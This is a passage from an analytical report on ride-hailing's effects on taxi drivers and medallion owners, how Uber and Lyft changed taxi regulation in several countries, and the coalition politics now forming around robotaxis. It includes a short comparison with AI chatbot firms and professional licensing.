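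Abraham and colleagues argue that the survey's figures for all drivers cannot show what happened to incumbents, because they mix incumbents with people who took up driving because of Uber. Restricting the sample to drivers on wages removes the newcomers but also most of the incumbents, who were self-employed. In addition, 54 per cent of the wage-earning taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2012 worked outside the industry group that contains taxi companies. People also often misreport self-employment in household surveys.

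The objection is persuasive. A 10 per cent fall may be right for employees, but the typical taxi driver was not an employee. The objection also explains how labour supply could hold steady while low earners left. A survey that draws a new sample each year shows about as many drivers as before, but not that some of them are different people.

The two studies' findings on pay may be closer than they appear. In uncapped areas, high earners' yearly income fell by almost 7 per cent while their estimated mileage rose by about 6 per cent, which works out to roughly 12 per cent less per mile. That is close to the 10 per cent fall in hourly pay, but it is only suggestive because the rise in mileage is not statistically significant.

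### How small pay cuts and ruinous debts can both be true

Losing $1,200 a year is unwelcome but survivable, while New York's medallion buyers lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in the same period. At an 8 per cent discount rate, a permanent loss of $1,200 a year has a present value of $15,000, a small fraction of the $343,000 that the average independent medallion lost between 2013 and 2016. The rest of the medallion's lost value was present and expected rent, and most drivers had never owned a share of it.

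Debt turned a modest fall in income into a crisis for those who owned a medallion. In a 2019 investigation for The New York Times, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times*, Rosenthal calculated that medallion buyers at the market's height typically earned about $5,000 a month and paid $4,500 to their lenders. A 10 per cent fall in income would have taken the remaining $500, while a lease driver facing the same fall could give up the lease.

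How far takings fell is disputed. Rosenthal put the drop in revenue per yellow cab at about 10 per cent since 2011, while the Taxi Medallion Task Force found that average daily fares had halved between 2013 and 2019. The 2012 fare increase explains some of the gap, because it raised the Task Force's 2013 starting point, but it was too small to explain all of it. Even a 10 per cent drop would have been enough to ruin many buyers.

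Almost none of this could appear in the tax study, which has no data on what a driver's medallion was worth. Interest on a business loan is deductible but repayments of principal are not, so a driver who sent much of a month's takings to a lender could still report ordinary earnings. The sample also omits drivers who had incorporated.

The study's estimates of incumbents' earnings also end in 2015, and it covers only exits by drivers who had left by 2016. From 2017, many platforms stopped telling the tax authority about drivers who took in less than $20,000, which made later records much less reliable. New York medallions lost a further $390,000 in value on average between 2016 and late 2019, but nobody has comparable evidence on what incumbent drivers earned in those years.

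### Owner-drivers' debts

About 4,000 drivers bought New York medallions between 2002 and 2014, according to Rosenthal. Estimates of what owners owed vary with who was counting:

- A city review in July 2019 found a median debt of about $500,000 among the drivers it surveyed, as CU Times (2019) reported.
- The Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, put the average closer to $600,000, according to Gothamist's *De Blasio Proposes Tougher Rules For Taxi Industry*.
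- Stephen Levin, who co-chaired the Task Force, told City & State (2020) that it was around $700,000.
- In 2022, 3,000 drivers eligible for a debt relief scheme owed an average of $550,000, according to PBS News Hour's *New York City announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers*.

A few very large loans would pull an average above a median, and the figures cover different groups. Even the lowest figure is three times what a medallion sold for in late 2019.

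Mohammed Hoque, a driver from Bangladesh, made about $30,000 in 2014, the year he agreed to buy a medallion for $1 million. With fees and interest, he would have to repay more than $1.7 million. The loans took $5,000 a month out of the $6,400 he could earn as an owner. He fell behind, and a debt collector seized the medallion five times. By the start of 2019, he had paid about $400,000 and still owed $915,000. He was living with his wife and three children in the studio apartment they had been trying to leave.

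The loan contracts made it hard for owners like Hoque to walk away. Lenders classified the loans as business loans, which carry fewer protections than consumer loans, although borrowers guaranteed them with everything they owned. Several banks also had borrowers sign a "confession of judgment", a document admitting default before the loan began. When prices fell, lenders used these confessions to obtain hundreds of court judgments that let them take money from borrowers' bank accounts.

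By May 2019 more than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy, and most of them had to give up their medallions. One was Yvon Augustin, who had paid $2,275 a month on his loan since 2006, which he said was over half his income. He believed he was paying off the loan until 2018, when the bank demanded the whole balance and he learned he had been paying only interest. When Rosenthal wrote about him, he was 69 and his children were supporting him.

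Some owner-drivers came out ahead. Some sold near the peak, and others borrowed against the rising price to buy a house or pay for college. One broker complained that owners had used their medallions "as an A.T.M." Lenders made the same argument in their own defence and added that regulators had approved their practices. The A.T.M. argument has some force for owners who cashed out a gain, but little for someone like Hoque, who bought at the peak and had no gain to borrow against.

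The apps did not cause all of this hardship. Almost everyone Rosenthal interviewed in the trade, including many lenders, thought inflated prices and risky loans would have brought the market down even without ride-hailing.

Eight New York drivers were known to have died by suicide around 2018. Rosenthal reported that three were medallion owners with overwhelming loans. Amid public concern about the deaths, the council paused new for-hire licences and created the Task Force. The deaths also changed how officials treated the debts, which they had largely regarded as a private matter before. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and medallion debt cannot account for the deaths of drivers who had none. Without a comparison with similar workers elsewhere, the number does not show how many deaths the crisis contributed to.

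### Lenders and the fund behind them

When a borrower stops paying, the borrower and lender share the loss on the medallion. In late 2019 Hoque's medallion would have sold for about $165,000, and he owed roughly $750,000 more than that. He bore that loss as long as he kept paying, but bankruptcy would have shifted most of it to his lenders. Adding the fall in medallion prices to lenders' bad debts therefore counts the same dollars twice.

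Three credit unions that specialised in medallion loans, Melrose, LOMTO and Bay Ridge, failed because they could not absorb their share of the losses. Their failure cost the federal fund that insures credit union deposits an estimated $765.5 million, according to the NCUA Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review*. CU Times' *More Aggressive Approach Needed by NCUA to Curb SIF Losses* (2019) reported that medallion loans made up about 71 per cent of Melrose's lending in mid-2018. Another credit union took over Melrose and LOMTO but refused their taxi loans. Insurance protected the savers, but credit unions pay for the fund, so institutions across the country that had never financed a taxi bore part of the cost of New York's medallion boom.

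Executives at the medallion lenders fared better than the institutions they ran. Robert Familant, head of Progressive Credit Union, made about $30 million in salary and deferred pay during the boom, including $4.8 million in bonuses and incentives in 2014. By 2012 Progressive was selling most of the loans it made to other institutions, which then carried the risk. Familant called this standard practice and said it did not reflect doubts about the market. Medallion Financial had also been reducing its medallion lending for years when its president, Andrew Murstein, called medallions "little cash cows" on television in 2012.

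Investors who later bought bad loans make it harder to tell who bore the losses. Marblegate, a private equity firm, said it had forgiven $140 million on 800 medallions, an average of $175,000 each, according to Gothamist's *Taxi drivers plead NYC offer better debt relief deal*. This relieved the borrowers but may have cost Marblegate far less than $140 million. For example, a firm that buys a $500,000 loan for $150,000 can forgive $300,000 and still make a profit if the borrower repays the rest. The earlier lender took the loss when it sold the loan.

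### Riders, new drivers and the full ledger

The best available figure for riders' gains is $6.8 billion in the United States in 2015. Cohen and colleagues, one of whom was an Uber economist, calculated it for UberX, Uber's standard service, and Berger and colleagues cite it in their working paper. It measures consumer surplus, the difference between the most that riders would have paid for their trips and what they did pay. Investors were subsidising fares that year, so part of the riders' gain was investors' money.

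Riders could not count on keeping all their gains from ride-hail. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), one of whom also worked for Uber, studied the effects of the company's fare increases. Drivers earned more per hour at first and worked longer, but riders took fewer trips, so drivers spent more of their time without passengers. Within about two months, hourly earnings were back near their old level. Riders waited less but were probably worse off overall.

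The apps did give many people a way to earn money. The number of self-employed drivers in the industry more than tripled from 2013 to 2016 and reached 1.3 million in 2019. The apps were especially useful to people who had lost jobs elsewhere. In places where Uber had operated for four years, a recent layoff raised the chance of taking up driving by 79 per cent of the average entry rate, according to Abraham and colleagues. Driving usually supplemented other income. The average newcomer in 2016 cleared $2,110 from driving that year, and three-quarters of newcomers also had a wage.

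New York's government had collected its money from medallion sales before the losses came. According to Windels Marx, Daus, the former TLC chair, said the city made more than $409 million from the 2013 and 2014 auctions and argued that it should return the money, starting with the owner-drivers who had bought medallions at those auctions. One of them, Wael Ghobrayal, paid $890,000 and could not both make his loan payments and support his three children.

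In the ledger below, figures are for New York unless the entry gives another area.

| Party | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Lease drivers | A way out of the lease | Flat fees on falling takings; in uncapped US areas, about $600 to $1,200 a year for incumbents who stayed |
| Owners who sold by 2014 | Up to $1 million or more per medallion | None on the medallion |
| Owner-drivers who bought late | Few | Debts of around $500,000 on an asset worth $165,000 in 2019 |
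| Fleet owners | Rents and rising prices before 2014 | Lower rents and medallion values |
| Medallion lenders | Interest and fees before 2014 | Bad loans, some of them sold on in time |
| Deposit insurance fund | None | $765.5 million on three credit unions |
| City government | Over $855 million from auctions and transfer taxes, 2002 to 2014 | Future auction income |
| Riders | $6.8 billion in 2015 from UberX, across the US | Some of that gain, when fares rose |
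| New app drivers | Flexible extra income, $2,110 on average for 2016 entrants across the US | Wear on their own cars |
| Platforms and their investors | Commission and a large market | Years of subsidised fares |

The columns cannot be added into a single total. Multiplying New York's 13,587 medallions by the fall in the average price between 2014 and late 2019 gives roughly $10.6 billion, but owners had paid far less than that, since many had bought long before the peak. The riders' figure covers one service nationwide for one year.

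If riders pay less or wait less because the cap no longer keeps competitors out, part of their gain is the rent that medallion owners used to collect. That money moved from owners to riders, so the economy as a whole lost less than the owners did and gained less than the riders did.

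## How ride-hail companies changed the rules

Taxi law in most US cities was an obstacle to the cheap services that drew passengers away from taxis. Uber and Lyft could keep those services running only if governments changed the law or declined to enforce it, and they planned their business around getting one of those outcomes. The law professors Pollman and Barry (2017) named this practice in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, defining it as running a business "in which changing the law is a significant part" of the plan.

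### How it differs from lobbying and from law-breaking

Companies that lobby are usually defending a business that is already legal. US carmakers have long fought fuel-efficiency rules, but making cars was already legal when they were founded. Tesla, by contrast, set out to sell cars directly to buyers, which many states prohibited. The difference is a matter of degree, and it applies to lines of business rather than whole companies. Google, for example, already had a legal search business when it started work on self-driving cars, which states had to allow on their roads.

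Federal Express is a borderline case. It started in 1971, tried to work within the air-cargo rules, and began lobbying hard to abolish them only in 1976. The definition in an earlier draft of Barry and Pollman (2016) referred to "entering" a business with legal change as part of the plan, which would exclude Federal Express. The published definition uses "pursuing" instead, which could include it.

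An unlicensed cab driver also breaks taxi law, but profits from staying unnoticed and does not want the law repealed, since repeal would let in competitors. A regulatory entrepreneur operates in public and wants the rule gone. According to Barry and Pollman, complying in the meantime is not a "first-order concern" for such a company, and a regulator's firm promise not to enforce a rule suits it as well as repeal. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), a law review article, argues that the practice offers overlooked opportunities for "democratic feedback". It can do so only if officials can see what the company is doing. In Portland, Oregon, in 2014, Uber behaved much more like the unlicensed driver, using software later known as Greyball to show suspected city inspectors cars that did not exist, so that they could not book a ride and collect evidence.

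### The method in order

The companies started carrying passengers and argued about permission afterwards. Uber reportedly ignored an early cease-and-desist demand from San Francisco's transit regulators. In Paris, it kept running UberPop after a new law made the service illegal, and it paid its drivers' fines.

Taxi laws were written decades before smartphones, so a ride-hail company could claim that its app put it in a new category the laws did not cover, even where their wording plainly covered it.

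While officials considered this claim, the company gained users as fast as it could. At one point Uber cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 per cent and covered the difference for drivers. A passenger then paid $15 for a ride that had cost $20, but the driver still received $16, the old fare less Uber's usual commission. Uber therefore lost a dollar on the ride before any other costs. The loss made more sense politically than commercially, because each new rider would complain if the city banned the service.

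Uber then asked its riders to lobby for it. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop, the company sent its users there the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of users wrote within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave its drivers alone. In Illinois, 25,000 people signed Uber's petition against a restrictive bill in the first hour, and the governor later vetoed it.

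If a city still resisted, the company could turn to a friendlier government nearby or to the state. Uber got into Portland by opening first across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in the surrounding suburbs. Going to the state was more powerful, since a state law can pre-empt local rules, overriding them and stopping the city from making new ones. In *Regulating Uber*, a comparison of three countries, the political scientist Thelen (2018) notes that some state legislatures overruled cities that wanted stricter rules. Collier, Dubal and Carter, who follow the same contest through cities, state legislatures and courts in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, found that most state bills on Uber won more than 70 per cent support from both parties.

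In Austin, Texas, Uber and Lyft tried a ballot measure before they turned to the state. The city council had required fingerprint checks for app drivers in December 2015. The companies spent more than $8 million on a local vote to replace the rule, lost it in May 2016 by 56 per cent to 44, and suspended service in the city. A year later Texas overrode the vote with a law that put ride-hail under state control and required no fingerprints, and both companies returned.

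### California invents a category

The most influential rules came from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and other charter vehicles, while cities regulate taxis. In 2012 its enforcement staff told Uber, Lyft and their rival SideCar to stop operating without authority, and issued $20,000 citations. In December the commission opened a proceeding to write rules for them. By the end of January 2013 it had agreed to let Uber operate in the meantime if it met interim safety requirements such as proof of insurance (The Next Web, 2013). Lyft and SideCar got similar agreements.

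Uber argued that it only ran an app and so fell outside the authority of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). It said Google had not become an energy utility by offering PowerMeter, software that showed households their electricity use. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejected the comparison because Uber collected the fare, kept a share and passed on the rest. The outcome might have been different for an app that only showed maps of available cars. Lyft and SideCar argued that their passengers' payments were voluntary. The commission cited a 1965 case about a skating arena owner who wanted to drive customers there, in which it had held that even a free ride counts as transport for compensation if the business benefits.

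The companies won on the more important question, whether their rides were prearranged. Charter vehicles may carry only passengers who have arranged the trip beforehand, and a taxi association objected that app rides were on demand. The commission ruled that they were prearranged because a passenger has to accept the company's terms and enter a location before the car arrives. It declined to set a minimum wait, although Washington state required 15 minutes and an international association of regulators had suggested 30. Either wait would have made the apps much less appealing. The ruling also meant that the state would regulate the companies, because it had authority over prearranged rides and cities such as San Francisco did not.

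In September 2013 the commission created a category of business called the "transportation network company", which uses an app to connect passengers with drivers in their own cars. Each company needed a permit, but its drivers did not. The company had to check drivers' criminal records, train them, enforce a ban on drugs and alcohol, and carry $1 million of insurance. The commission did not limit the number of cars or control fares. It rejected Uber's description of its own business, but Uber still got most of what it needed. Uber had welcomed the draft decision that July in a blog post, *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013), three weeks before it filed the PowerMeter comparison.

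The insurance rule left a gap in coverage between rides. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver in San Francisco was involved in a fatal accident while waiting for a request with his app open. KQED (2014) reported that Uber said its policy did not apply because he was neither carrying a passenger nor on his way to one. That left the victim's family to claim on the driver's much smaller personal policy. The legislature then set separate insurance requirements for different stages of a driver's work, and the commission implemented them in November 2014, according to a CPUC resolution (2016).

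Uber still broke rules after it gained legal recognition. The CPUC's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) penalised an Uber subsidiary for withholding data required under the 2013 rules.

### Proposition 22

The 2013 rules left open whether app drivers were employees. In 2019 California passed Assembly Bill 5, which treats a worker as an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. A ride-hail company would struggle to show that about driving. Employee status would have entitled drivers to the minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance.

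Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that classed their drivers as independent contractors. They spent about $200 million on it, roughly ten times what their opponents spent and a record for a California ballot measure at the time. It passed in November 2020 with almost 59 per cent of the vote.

The measure gave drivers some benefits in exchange, including a health insurance subsidy for those who work enough hours and a guarantee of 120 per cent of the local minimum wage. The guarantee covers only "engaged" time, from accepting a request to completing the trip. A driver who is engaged for six of ten hours online is therefore guaranteed 72 per cent of the minimum wage, averaged over all ten hours, plus a mileage payment towards the cost of the car.

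The companies spent $200 million to win the ballot measure. A trial judge struck it down in 2021, an appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in July 2024. But the appeals court had removed a clause that would have made it nearly impossible for legislators to give drivers collective bargaining. With that clause gone, California passed a law in October 2025 allowing about 800,000 app drivers to unionise while remaining contractors. The companies dropped their opposition in a deal that also cut the insurance they must carry against accidents caused by uninsured motorists.

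### Germany, Sweden and China

Before Uber arrived, Germany regulated taxis much as US cities did, with local limits on their number. In April 2014, Uber launched UberPop, a service in which unlicensed drivers used their own cars. Taxi companies went to court at once. Hamburg issued an injunction within days of the service's arrival there in July, a court ordered Uber to stop the service nationwide in September, and a Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015.

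Thelen attributes the difference to organisation and timing. National taxi associations made the dispute a national one, so Uber could not play one city off against another. Early injunctions also kept drivers away, so waits were long and few riders became loyal. The courts considered whether Uber had broken the law, and its popularity counted for little. In a 2019 lecture, summarised in STIAS's *Regulating Uber* (2019), Thelen warned that governments have to act quickly because no politician wants to take away a service that people have come to rely on. Uber later rebuilt its German business by working with licensed hire-car firms.

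Sweden had abolished its limits on taxi numbers in 1990, so Uber could operate much like any other taxi brand. The conflict there was about tax. Swedish taxis must carry a meter, which gives the authorities a record of earnings. Uber's app calculated the fare instead, and drivers typically set the meter to a minimum of 90 kronor however long the trip. The money passed through the Netherlands, where the Swedish tax agency could not see it. Taxi firms, unions and tax officials could all object to this, and they appealed to the public as taxpayers rather than as passengers. UberPop closed in 2016, but Uber's service with licensed drivers survived. A government commission proposed replacing the meter with equipment that could report app fares to the tax authorities.

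Thelen supports this account with interviews and 631 newspaper articles published up to June 2016. The taxi industry appeared in 58 per cent of the German articles, and tax authorities in 28 per cent of the Swedish ones. Press coverage is better evidence of what people argued about than of why one side won. Still, Germany and the United States began with similar taxi laws and reached very different outcomes, so the strictness of the old rules cannot explain the difference.

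The Chinese case helps show whether the method depends on elections. *From Taxi to Didi* (Xiong and Qiao, 2025) reports on 339 interviews in 21 cities about the rise of Didi, the country's main ride-hail platform. Taxi drivers could not vote officials out, but they could block roads, and local officials feared that spreading unrest would hurt their careers. One monitoring group recorded 1,204 collective actions related to taxis and ride-hail between 2014 and 2024. In Qingdao, drivers timed their strikes around an international summit in 2018, and the city severely restricted the platforms.

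Riders had influence too. When the transport ministry published restrictive draft rules in 2015, middle-class passengers, academics and the press attacked them, and another central agency objected that such limits harmed competition. The final rules of 2016 were milder but vague. They called for "high-quality services and differentiated operations" and left the details to local governments, which were facing the strikes. This hurt the platforms, whereas moving the decision from city to state had helped them in California.

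Xiong and Qiao examined the rules of 252 cities and found that all but two set minimum standards for ride-hail cars, often requiring them to cost at least 1.2 times as much as a taxi. Beijing and Shanghai also required drivers to hold local household registration, which is very hard for migrants to get. Taiyuan tried to buy off the opposition to Didi. It made its 8,200 taxis switch to electric cars built by BYD, a manufacturer investing in the city, and offered up to 220,000 yuan towards each car's 300,000 yuan price. Resistance to Didi eased, and five taxi drivers whom the researchers happened to hail in 2019 said their business had picked up, though five drivers are thin evidence.

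### Did better service justify it?

Dubal, a critic of the ride-hail companies, provides some of the best evidence in their favour. *Rule-Making as Structural Violence* draws on interviews with San Francisco taxi drivers who had spent years asking the city for a single dispatch system covering every cab. Cab and dispatch companies resisted, and the city did nothing. Uber then supplied what those drivers had wanted. Elsewhere too, passengers had put up with ageing cars and long waits under outdated caps on taxi numbers. No single rider had enough at stake to fight a cap. Barry and Pollman point out that an app can change that by letting riders protest at the press of a button, but they add that the company will use this power for its own ends. During New York's 2015 fight over a cap on app cars, Uber's app showed a 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan whenever users checked.

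Taxi drivers complained of unequal treatment. San Francisco had recently sold 900 medallions but would not make app drivers follow the rules that gave those medallions their value. App drivers avoided the limits on numbers and fares that taxi drivers still had to obey, though they had to supply and maintain their own cars. Dubal writes that taxi and app drivers now earn roughly 65 per cent of what they did in 2010, but does not explain how that figure was calculated. That drop is far larger than the losses Abraham and colleagues found in tax records up to 2015, though it describes a later period in one city.

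Riders could have had much of the benefit without every rule change the companies won. New York and Sweden both required app drivers to hold a commercial licence, and the service was popular in both places. Poor taxi service is a strong argument against the cap, but a weaker one for allowing unlicensed drivers, gaps in insurance or a pay guarantee that excludes waiting time.

### What the method needs, and whether AI firms have it

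Barry and Pollman's conditions for success include the ability to grow fast, reach users directly and appeal to both rich and ordinary people. AI chatbots meet these conditions at least as well as Uber did, since they can add users without recruiting drivers and many people use them daily. Rallying those users could be harder, because a ban on AI legal advice would remove only one of a chatbot's many uses, whereas a ban on taxi apps would have taken away the whole service. People who cannot afford a lawyer or a doctor would make sympathetic campaigners, as Uber's drivers did, but unlike the drivers they do not depend on the product for income.

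Unclear law also helps. In the United States, people may generally write their own wills and argue their own cases, and the offence of unauthorized practice is doing such work for somebody else. A chatbot could be compared to a self-help book or an unlicensed adviser, and which it more closely resembles is as open to argument as the meaning of "prearranged" was in 2013. Under the CPUC's reasoning about who controls the transaction, a general chatbot sold by subscription would fare better than a service that charges for each case it handles.

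The type of penalty matters because a company can treat fines as a business expense, but its executives are reluctant to risk prison. Some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, and this has restrained payment start-ups. Unauthorized practice of law can also be a crime. In January 2023 the start-up DoNotPay dropped a plan to have a chatbot coach a defendant in traffic court. Its chief executive said state bar officials had warned of jail.

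The method works best against state and local rules, which are easier to change than national ones, and a company can choose where to start. It suits US professional licensing because each state runs its own system. Pre-emption may be harder to obtain, since Congress would have to override the states' rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

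Regulatory entrepreneurs fare worst in federal court, where judges are appointed for life and need not care how many users a company has. Copyright suits there ruined the music-sharing service Napster and the television-streaming company Aereo. AI developers face copyright suits in the same courts, but they have far more money than either company had. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and it remained in business.

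Robotaxi companies are in a weaker position than chatbot makers, although they sell the same service as Uber. Every additional car costs money and is visible to inspectors on the street. In California, a company needs state permits before it can charge for driverless rides, so it has to win permission before it has many riders to mobilise. Opposition can also start early. In 2024, a trial of 400 driverless taxis in Wuhan, China, was enough to alarm local taxi drivers, according to Xiong and Qiao. Robotaxi companies have no drivers, so they cannot respond to such opposition as Uber did in New York, with advertisements in which its drivers described how the work had rescued them from unemployment.

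## Who allied with whom, from Uber to driverless taxis

A political coalition is a set of groups that work for the same decision, often for different reasons, and its members can disagree on everything else. New York's fleet owners and lease drivers fought each other over the price of a shift, but both wanted the city to limit the number of Uber cars. The city refused in 2015 but imposed a limit in 2018. By 2026 Uber was siding with drivers' groups to slow down robotaxis.

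### Olson's argument about group size

The best-known theory of which groups manage to act together comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the economist Mancur Olson. He argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will usually organise better than a large group whose members each have a little, even if the large group has more to gain in total. The argument rests on four premises:

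- The benefit is collective. If a city limits app cars, every medallion owner gains, including those who did nothing to bring the limit about.
- Members compare what a contribution costs them with what it brings them personally.
- In a large group, no single contribution is big enough to change what the others do.
- Nobody can compel members to contribute or offer contributors a separate reward.

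A member of a group profits from funding its lobbying only if their own share of the resulting gain exceeds what they spend. Suppose each extra dollar of lobbying earns New York's medallion owners $100 as a group, spread evenly over the city's 13,587 medallions. An owner-driver with one medallion gets back less than a cent for each dollar and does better by letting others pay. A fleet with 200 medallions gets back $1.47 and will spend the dollar even if nobody else does. A rider's share of any citywide saving is smaller than the owner-driver's share of the owners' gain.

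Olson allowed for exceptions to the fourth premise. A large group can organise if its members must pay dues, or if contributors get something that others don't, such as a union's legal help.

### Several interests under one label

The taxi industry was itself a coalition. The table shows how four measures would affect its members and the app drivers, judging by how each group earned its money.

| Measure | Lease drivers | Indebted owner-drivers | Fleet owners | Lenders | Licensed app drivers |
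|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on new app cars | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Lower ceiling on lease fees | Gain | Little effect | Lose | Lose, as medallions earn less | No effect |
| Reduction of medallion debts | No effect | Gain | Gain if in debt | Lose unless someone pays them | No effect |
| Minimum pay for app drivers | Gain if they switch | Gain from dearer competitors | Mixed | Mixed | Gain |

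The limit on new app cars is the only measure in the table that every group could support. Minimum pay for app drivers both helps and hurts fleet owners. It makes Uber rides more expensive, which sends passengers back to taxis, but it also gives lease drivers more reason to leave.

Owners and lenders went to court to protect the medallion's exclusive rights. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, campaigned mainly over working conditions. It became well known in May 1998, when more than 12,000 yellow-cab drivers struck against rules that would have quadrupled their insurance costs and tripled some fines, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank. The law bars its members from joining a traditional union. Olson's premises imply that an organisation with thousands of members and no power to make drivers pay dues would probably stay weak.

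### The cap that failed in 2015

In the summer of 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a bill to limit the large app companies' growth to about 1 per cent a year while the city studied traffic. The taxi side, which had given more than $550,000 to his 2013 campaign, looked like Olson's small, well-organised group. In July de Blasio dropped the cap before the council voted, and Uber agreed to share data for the study.

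Riders were the large, scattered group that Olson expected to stay silent. Uber organised them through its app, as it did elsewhere, and paid for the advertising. It could afford this because, as a single company, it would collect most of the gain from winning. Its *s* in the formula was close to 1, whereas hundreds of owners and lenders shared the gain on the taxi side. Because a small group lost to an even smaller one, the 2015 fight is weaker evidence against Olson than it first seems.

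In January 2016 a City of New York study attributed slower traffic in central Manhattan mainly to deliveries, construction and a growing population, which left the taxi side without its main public argument for a cap on ride-hail vehicles. The study did not recommend a cap.

### Why a cap passed in 2018

On 8 August 2018 the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. By then medallions had lost most of their value and the specialist lenders were failing. The taxi owners were no richer or better organised than before, so their concentrated interest cannot explain why they won this time.

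Congestion had become a stronger argument. Between early 2015 and 2018, monthly taxi trips fell from over 13 million to under 9 million, while app trips rose from 2 million to 17 million, according to The Century Foundation. The apps gained more than three times as many trips as taxis lost, so most of the new trips could not have come from yellow cabs. Bruce Schaller, who had co-written the 1990s study of the taxi trade, estimated in 2017 that the apps had added 600 million miles of driving to the city's streets in three years.

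App drivers had also changed sides, or at least had reason to. In 2015 Uber could present a cap as a threat to people who wanted to start driving. By 2018 existing app drivers were competing with thousands of newcomers for the same passengers. A pause on new licences protected drivers who already had one, as the 1937 cap had protected existing taxi owners. It also made app-car licences scarce, so new drivers without one had to rent a licensed car.

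The Taxi Workers Alliance organised taxi and app drivers together, which made it harder for Uber to present the dispute as a fight between established taxi interests and new drivers. Uber and its competitors offered a $100 million fund for struggling medallion owners if the council dropped the cap. The fund would have helped owners but not lease drivers or app drivers, and the council went ahead with the cap.

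The Century Foundation believes the drivers' suicides convinced policymakers that conditions had become unsustainable for taxi and app drivers alike. That is a plausible reading by a sympathetic observer, but traffic, pay and the union's membership also changed over the same three years, and two decisions by one city are too little evidence to tell which factor mattered most. The decisions do show a limit of Olson's theory. It predicts who will organise, but the better-organised side can still lose if public opinion shifts or its opponents' supporters change their minds.

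### A pay floor that counts waiting time

The council also told the TLC to set minimum pay for app drivers. The commission had already hired two economists, James Parrott and Michael Reich, to study the question. They found that the median app driver made $14.25 an hour in late 2017 after paying for the car, fuel and insurance. They proposed a floor of $17.22, which would raise pay for 85 per cent of drivers. They set it above the city's coming $15 minimum wage because app drivers, as independent contractors, pay more payroll tax and get no paid leave.

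The TLC adopted the rule in December 2018 and brought it into force the following February. It sets pay for each trip:

minimum pay = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) / utilisation

The mileage rate covers the cost of the car, and the time rate is $17.22 divided by 60. Utilisation, the share of working time that drivers spend with a passenger, was 58 per cent at the start. For a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip, the mileage and time pay add up to $13.34, and dividing by 0.58 raises this to $23.00. The extra $9.66 pays for the time and miles between passengers, which California's Proposition 22 guarantee leaves out.

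Parrott and Reich were responding to the platforms' incentive to keep many idle cars nearby so that riders wait less. Without a pay floor, drivers bear the cost of that idle time. Under the formula, if utilisation fell to 50 per cent, platforms would have to pay $26.69 for the same trip. However, from 2019 the platforms raised utilisation by locking some drivers out of their apps at quiet times, so a driver could earn more per hour online but get fewer hours.

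### Uber becomes an incumbent

Uber took away much of the rent that medallion owners collected, but it still needed drivers, so much of the pay for driving survived. Robotaxis remove that pay too. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the Taxi Workers Alliance, called robotaxis a threat to "the idea of this job at all" (Nessen, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, 2026).

Uber now has a market position to defend. In February 2026 it dispatched 505,963 trips a day in New York, compared with 203,883 for Lyft and 117,694 for yellow cabs, according to city figures in Streetsblog NYC (2026). Uber had 61 per cent of these trips and yellow cabs had 14 per cent. Uber's spokesman, Josh Gold, urged regulators to think about labour displacement, congestion and accessibility, which the taxi side had once raised as objections to Uber.

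Uber's main competitor in robotaxis is Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo has its own technology and can take bookings through its own app, so it doesn't need Uber or its drivers. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, reports that Uber has been asking lawmakers in New Jersey, Washington and elsewhere to require a "hybrid network", in which any robotaxi operator must also offer human drivers. In New Jersey, Uber's lobbyists proposed that humans drive at least 85 per cent of an operator's rides during a three-year pilot. To give 1,500 robotaxi rides a day, a company would have to supply at least 8,500 rides with human drivers. Uber could do that easily, but Waymo would have to build a driver network or work through a company that had one. Waymo calls such rules unnecessary and points to cities where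 it already operates alongside ride-hail.

The proposal would protect drivers for a while, whatever Uber's motive. Robotaxis make up less than 0.5 per cent of Uber's trips so far, but the company has put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in companies that develop them. A former Uber executive told the Financial Times that "for AVs to scale, drivers have to lose". Manny Pastreich, president of 32BJ SEIU, a New York service workers' union, said pressure from Uber and labour had helped delay the rollout, but he was not counting on Uber's support to last.

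Drivers have reason for the same caution, because Waymo launched in Atlanta in 2025 through Uber's own app. A union of Uber and Lyft drivers there now says that Waymo is pushing down their pay, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026). The claim is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it the way Abraham and colleagues tested Uber's effect on taxi drivers.

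### New York lets Waymo's permit lapse

In August 2025 New York City allowed Waymo to test eight cars, with a person at the wheel and no passengers. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless pilots elsewhere in the state. Cities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in, and each company would have paid a $1 million fee to take part.

Hochul withdrew the plan in February, before lawmakers had formally considered it. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes the reversal as a victory for an unusual alliance of unions, safety campaigners and the Independent Drivers Guild, an Uber-backed group for app drivers. The Taxi Workers Alliance, which now represents 28,000 drivers, also praised the decision, according to The Star's *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). Two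 Bronx legislators introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

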